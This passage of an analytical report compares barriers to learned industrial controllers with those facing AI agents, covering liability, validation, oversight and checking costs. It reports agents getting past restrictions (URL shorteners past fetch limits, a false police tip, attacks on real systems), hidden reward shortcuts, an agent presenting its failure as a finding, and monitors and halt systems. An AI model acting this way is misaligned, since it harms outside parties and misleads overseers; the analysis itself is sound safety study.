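EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. By August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve others had drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their contracts say who is responsible for safety updates and whether their insurance covers software. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release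 for insurance brokers, warns that the German law could leave gaps in businesses' cover. Both sources are written for readers with a professional interest in these risks, but neither gives an example of an owner rejecting a learned controller because of them.

Liability has seldom been shown to decide whether a policy was deployed, though it is often cited as a barrier. None of the owners in the earlier sections gave it as the reason for refusing or restricting a policy. Imubit's sales also suggest that buyers and sellers can usually agree on terms, even in refineries.

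This evidence is limited because companies often settle disputes privately and rarely publish their contracts. A project that ended when the lawyers could not agree might leave no public record. An insurer's written refusal to cover a plant under learned control, or a higher premium for the same plant, would be much stronger evidence than another survey in which managers name liability as a concern.

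## Which barriers return when AI agents are deployed

Businesses quickly adopted AI agents in 2025 and 2026, mainly for programming and office work, and gave them tools such as a web browser, a file system or the company's own software. Managers who use agents face some of the same decisions as the managers at Yokkaichi, such as how much to let the software do without approval and who pays if it does damage. But the barriers may not be the same, because an agent differs from a learned controller in several ways.

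### How agents differ from plant controllers

The controllers in the Trane trials had to experiment on the plant to learn what each setting did. An agent needs far less local data because its developer has trained the underlying model on a vast amount of text and code, and usually with RL on tasks that software can grade. A company that wants an agent to check invoices has to connect it to the accounts and describe the job, but it doesn't need years of records that include checking mistakes. The shortage of samples, which Bloor and colleagues tentatively blamed for RL's slow progress in industry, is a minor problem for companies that use agents. The agent may still lack local knowledge, such as the fact that one supplier always sends its invoices twice.

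The range of possible actions is much larger. The software in the Trane trials could score all of its roughly 100,000 permitted candidates before picking one. If an agent writes a command of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and has 50,000 tokens to choose from at each position, the number of possible commands is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

Most of an agent's possible outputs are nonsense, but nobody can list and check the rest. Owners therefore restrict the agent's tools and permissions, which is a much cruder form of control. For example, an agent with permission to submit web forms can use it to book a hotel or to send a report to the police.

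Many of these tasks have no fallback controller. That matters less than it would on a distillation column, which always needs a controller, because a half-written report can wait. Stopping is harder when an agent is answering customers or has moved half the records from one database to another. A person must then take over, and may need hours to work out what the agent has already done.

AI agents have also spread much faster than learned controllers did. By October 2026, Google's chatbot app and the AI mode of its search engine together had more than a billion users, according to 鲍's article *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* on a Chinese financial news site. Most of these people probably ask questions and delegate little work, so the figure overstates the use of agents. But a company can try an agent on a few tasks for the price of a subscription, whereas trying a learned controller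 on a cooling plant takes months of engineering.

### Restrictions that agents worked around

The facility managers in the Trane trials could recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to write down their limits in advance. There were 59 limits on the settings alone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a similar problem with Claude models, which took unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

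Anthropic groups the actions into four kinds. For each kind, the table lists a simple rule that might have prevented it and the problem with that rule.

| What Claude did | A possible written rule | Trouble with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Run commands only on servers that belong to the task | The agent has to identify correctly which servers those are |
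| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Ask before submitting any form | Many harmless searches and bookings also use forms |
| Got around a token or fee that protected some data | Use only the access supplied for the task | A reused token may look like an ordinary part of a web address |
| Used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool | Block those services | Other websites can also redirect a request |

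*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sensitive form was the Philadelphia Police Department's online tip page and that the tip was invented. Anthropic found most of its cases only through a review of transcripts that began in July 2026. Google's cooling system checked its limits continuously, which was possible because they applied to sensor readings, but someone has to interpret an agent's transcript to know whether a form was sensitive.

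An engineer had to give the chiller networks a number for an unacceptable temperature. A general-purpose model has been trained on a great deal of text about false police reports and would probably identify filing one as wrong if asked. Agents therefore reduce the work of writing down every limit, but they add a different difficulty because a model may state a rule correctly and still break it during a task.

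It is hard to tell how often this happens because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, and some of the behaviour would have been easy to overlook if a person had done it. Even so, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such actions.

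That decision meets the standard of evidence used for plants, since an owner restricted a working system and recorded the reason. However, the restriction applied only to Anthropic's own tests, and the company kept selling Claude to customers who connect it to the internet. Testing without the live internet also weakens validation, because the tests are less like the conditions in which customers use the model.

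The monitoring resembles an interlock. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, or for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Rijo, the new tooling blocked every case in Anthropic's report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. A pressure trip at a plant compares one measurement with one threshold, whereas a classifier has to recognise forms of misbehaviour that its designers may not have anticipated, so the classifier itself needs a good deal of validation.

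### A penalty applied to the wrong text

Reward design caused trouble in Darmstadt because the reward did not penalise frequent reversals of the storage tank. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake at Google that was harder to see. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts during training, but accidentally applied the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

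A small invented model shows how this can happen. Suppose a shortcut adds *g* to the reward for a task, the penalty is λ, and the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning with probability *m*. If the penalty applies to every shortcut, the net gain from taking one is *g* − λ. If it applies only to shortcuts that the reasoning mentions, the expected gain is

$$g - \lambda m$$

With *g* = 1 and λ = 3, every shortcut loses 2 under the intended penalty. Under the misapplied penalty, a model that mentions 90% of its shortcuts loses an average of 1.7 per shortcut, but one that mentions only 20% gains 0.4. Training can raise the reward by making shortcuts rarer or by making the model mention fewer of them. The second may be easier, because the model keeps the extra reward from the shortcut.

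At Darmstadt, engineers could see the tank reversing no matter how the reward changed the policy. People supervising an AI agent rely partly on its written reasoning to find out what it is doing, and a bad reward can make that reasoning less reliable, so the problem becomes harder to discover. Google gave this training run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

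Companies that use AI agents largely avoid having to design rewards. The developer has already chosen the rewards used in training, and the company describes the job in ordinary language. The difficulty returns in a milder form, since the company still has to explain what good work looks like. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave a model, Claude Fable 5.1, many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model did not pick up the standard from the examples and produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

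### Tests that a model may recognise

A fixed plant policy responds only to its inputs, so it makes the same choices in a simulator that supplies the same readings as the real plant. The simulation-to-reality gap therefore comes from errors in the simulator. An AI agent's inputs include clues that may lead a capable model to suspect it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or an unusually tempting opportunity to cheat.

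Considering the possibility is not the same as behaving differently because of it. But if behaviour does differ, the test result can be badly misleading. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, and let *b*ₛ and *b*ₙ be its rates of bad behaviour with and without that suspicion. The overall rate is

$$b = p\,b_s + (1-p)\,b_n$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it does not. If it suspected a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate of misbehavior would be about 0.3%. If it suspected a test in only 10% of its real work, the rate there would be about 4.5%, or 15 times higher. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.3% estimate more precise but no closer to 4.5%.

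The opposite mistake has already caused damage. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. One outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. Dividing the number of incidents by the 481 million transcripts would not give a reliable failure rate, because in most of those runs the model presumably had no comparable opportunity to cause harm.

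When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This suggests that the models might not have behaved well even if they had recognised that the systems were real. However, this is only one transcript, and being assigned to carry out a cyberattack is unusual. Anthropic also found that the models stayed within the exercises they were given and in some cases tried to stop.

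In another of the incidents, 87% of the model's recorded reasoning treated the attacked systems as part of the authorised exercise, only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party, and none described the environment as a simulation, SecurityWeek reports. The model had the right rule, to attack only the test systems, but applied it to the wrong computers. The Trane policy made a comparable error when it relied on a faulty sensor to meet a correct temperature limit, although checking one instrument could fix that error.

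Performance is easier to validate than good behaviour because a company can try the agent on its own work. Epoch AI did this with tasks such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. In its October 2026 test, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues still count every task as failed, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too small a token budget for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

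*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round a few weeks later with newer models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A customer choosing between them by benchmark score would have missed a large difference in usefulness. The proxy cost used in chip placement had the same weakness, since it hardly predicted which of two good layouts had better timing. Similarly, some Google staff found Gemini 4 weaker at practical coding than its benchmark results suggested, according to 鲍, who cites a Bloomberg report. Google denies this, and other employees consider the model among the best.

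An agent can score high on average and still produce almost no work that a company can use without checking. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, the agent must meet all of them, and its chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. An agent that meets 82% of the criteria would complete about 2% of tasks perfectly. At 95% it would complete 36%, and at 99% it would complete 82%. Real criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows why an agent may appear unready for months and then take over a task fairly suddenly. Epoch has seen this happen with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on its first attempt, so Epoch removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

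The same thing may soon happen with harder tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than their predecessors. So poor work is a temporary barrier for many tasks. It will probably remain hard to tell good work from bad for longer, because a company has to check an agent's work to find out whether it is reliable enough to leave unchecked.

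Agents can build a reliability record faster than plant controllers can. A learned controller for one column gains experience only as fast as that column runs, but thousands of copies of the same agent can do similar tasks in parallel. By the calculation used for safety functions, 30,000 tasks without a serious error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, and a large company might collect that many in a week. The record is useful only if future tasks resemble past ones and the model stays the same. Epoch's two rounds were less than a month apart, and by the second a newer version of each leading model was available.

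### Authority in stages

An owner can hand authority to an agent in stages, as the plants did with their policies, but a short stage may prove little. Suppose a clinic lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

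The first stage works like the advisory period at Yokkaichi, and the short list works like a setpoint range. The list would probably improve safety more than the review, since it rules out the most dangerous drugs whatever the AI recommends.

The numbers of patients are too small to establish much by themselves. If the physician found no errors among the first 100 patients, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A serious mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing before the weekly sampling began. That may be acceptable for acne treatments, because most errors would cause irritation or delay and a patient can stop using a cream, but the same schedule would be hard to defend for heart drugs.

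Many companies limit how much their agents do without people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had built agents. It found that 68% of production agents carry out at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and that 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their work. Reliability was the developers' greatest challenge. These findings are better evidence than general concerns about AI because they describe restrictions on systems in use. But practitioners chose whether to answer the survey, so the results may not represent all production agents. Newer models can also work for much longer without help, so the ten-step limit has probably loosened since.

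Close supervision also takes time. If an agent handles 200 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each of three approvals per request (invented figures), the approvals take five hours. Google's operators asked for the AI to control their cooling plants directly, partly because they were tired of entering its recommendations. People who approve an agent's actions all day have the same reason to want it to act without approval. They may also start to approve actions without checking them, which is worse than removing the step because the company will believe that someone is checking.

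The developers of the most capable models have also imposed their own restrictions, for reasons closer to industrial safety. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the development of new models after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face during a model evaluation, and after early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the new safeguards meant to guide the pace of development. From 20 September to 1 October, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

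OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's staff and release to customers, with a review before each move. During research, the model trains without live internet access, and a central system can halt its output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. Halting the model is much like a plant's emergency stop, but an agent that issues a command every five seconds could issue seven more before the halt took effect. Halting its output also does not undo what it has already done, whereas a safety system on a column closes valves to bring the process to a safe state.

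OpenAI also wants each training run to have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before. Engineers assessing a pressure trip can use failure records from thousands of similar valves, but the most relevant records for a model more capable than any earlier one do not exist yet.

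### Liability for what an agent does

A learned controller mostly endangers its owner's equipment and staff, but an agent with a browser can harm people who have no contract with its owner or developer, as happened with the police department in Philadelphia.

The law already attributes many of an agent's actions to the company that uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' software agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. If a company's AI agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of ten, the company may therefore have to pay for all 1,000, unless the terms of sale or the rules on mistakes release it.

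In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the tribunal awarded him about C$800. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned only a chatbot's answer and a small sum, but the reasoning would apply easily to an agent that issues a refund or changes a booking.

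California has barred a similar argument by statute. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Under the law, some person or company must answer for the agent, but the user, the developer and any firm that adapted the model can still dispute who pays. If an agent damaged a company's server in Europe, the company would have to rely on national law, because the new Product Liability Directive protects only individuals. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

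No insurer's written refusal to cover a learned controller has come to light, but written exclusions do exist for generative AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. It is unclear how many insurers use them or whether any customer gave up an agent as a result. Companies kept adopting agents that year, so liability seems to have affected how they use agents more than whether they use them. Many of the losses so far have also been small enough for a company to absorb without a claim.

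### From installation cost to checking cost

The largest cost of a learned controller in the invented cooling-plant example was engineering at the site. An agent has hardly any equivalent for simple tasks, but someone usually has to check its work. Let *h* be the cost of having an employee do a task, *c* the price of the agent's attempt, *v* the cost of checking it and *p* the probability that the result is acceptable. If the employee redoes every failed task from the beginning, the agent saves money when

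$$c + v + (1-p)h < h \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{c+v}{h}$$

Suppose a task takes an employee two hours, worth $100, and an agent's attempt costs $5. To break even, the agent has to succeed 30% of the time if checking its work takes half an hour, worth $25, and 80% of the time if checking takes an hour and a half. A market analysis can take almost as long to check as to write, but code with good automatic tests is quick to check, which may help explain why programming was among the first uses of agents.

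Safeguards add to the price of computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If OpenAI passed the full increase on to customers, the attempt in the example would cost $6 instead of $5, and the required success rate would rise by only one percentage point. An extra 20% is a serious expense for a developer that spends billions on computing, but it is unlikely to decide whether a customer uses an agent.

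### The case against the comparison

The best argument that industrial RL is a poor guide to agents is that companies have adopted agents readily. Agents can do far more than setpoint controllers and have weaker guarantees, so if validation and unwritten limits were strong barriers, companies should have hesitated over agents at least as much. A sceptic could conclude that RL spread slowly in industry simply because it offered a small improvement over PID and MPC at a high price, and that its other difficulties would have mattered little if the gains had been larger. The refineries that bought Imubit's controllers fit this view, because they accepted those difficulties where a small gain was worth millions of dollars.

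The sceptic can add that general-purpose models keep improving without any effort from the customer. The Darmstadt policy would still ignore electricity prices if nobody had retrained it, but a company whose agent fails at a task this month can try a better model next month. Engineers can also give an agent a limit in plain words, and the agent can ask when the limit is unclear, which no chiller controller could do.

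These points are largely right about whether companies will use agents, but weaker on how much authority companies will give them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, agents were widely used but people intervened often. Similarly, Google's operators used the learned recommendations for some time before they let the software control a plant. Adoption may be fast largely because a company can begin at the advisory stage at almost no cost. Letting an agent act without review requires the same sort of evidence as letting a policy control two valves, and cheap access does not provide that evidence.

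In other respects, the comparison makes deploying agents look safer than it is. A web page or an email may include instructions meant to take control of any agent that reads it, while a column contains no text written by strangers. The safety systems at Yokkaichi worked because the policy had no way to reach them. An agent that can write code and find software flaws may be able to get around a limit that exists only in software, as Claude did with its fetch tool. Protection that depends on an agent staying within its permissions is therefore weaker than a physical safeguard such as a relief valve.

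| Barrier | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of local data | Hardly at all | The developer has trained the model in advance |
| Installation cost | Weakly | Trying an agent is cheap, but checking its work may not be |
| Liability | Weakly so far | Companies proceed despite unsettled responsibility and possible gaps in insurance |
| Reward design | Strongly for developers, weakly for customers | Developers set the rewards, and customers give instructions in words |
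| Safety | Strongly for the most capable models, weakly for routine office work | Developers have paused training and cut internet access, while most office errors are reversible |
| Unwritten limits | Strongly | An agent can break a rule that it could have stated correctly |
| Validation | Strongly | Benchmarks predict real work poorly, and a model may recognise a test |

The rating for liability is the least certain. Companies could quickly become more cautious about agents that act on other people's systems if one caused a large loss to an outside party and the user, the developer and the insurer all refused to pay. A single event is less likely to change the rating for validation, because a company that wants to stop reviewing an agent's work has to validate the agent again for each new model and each new kind of task.
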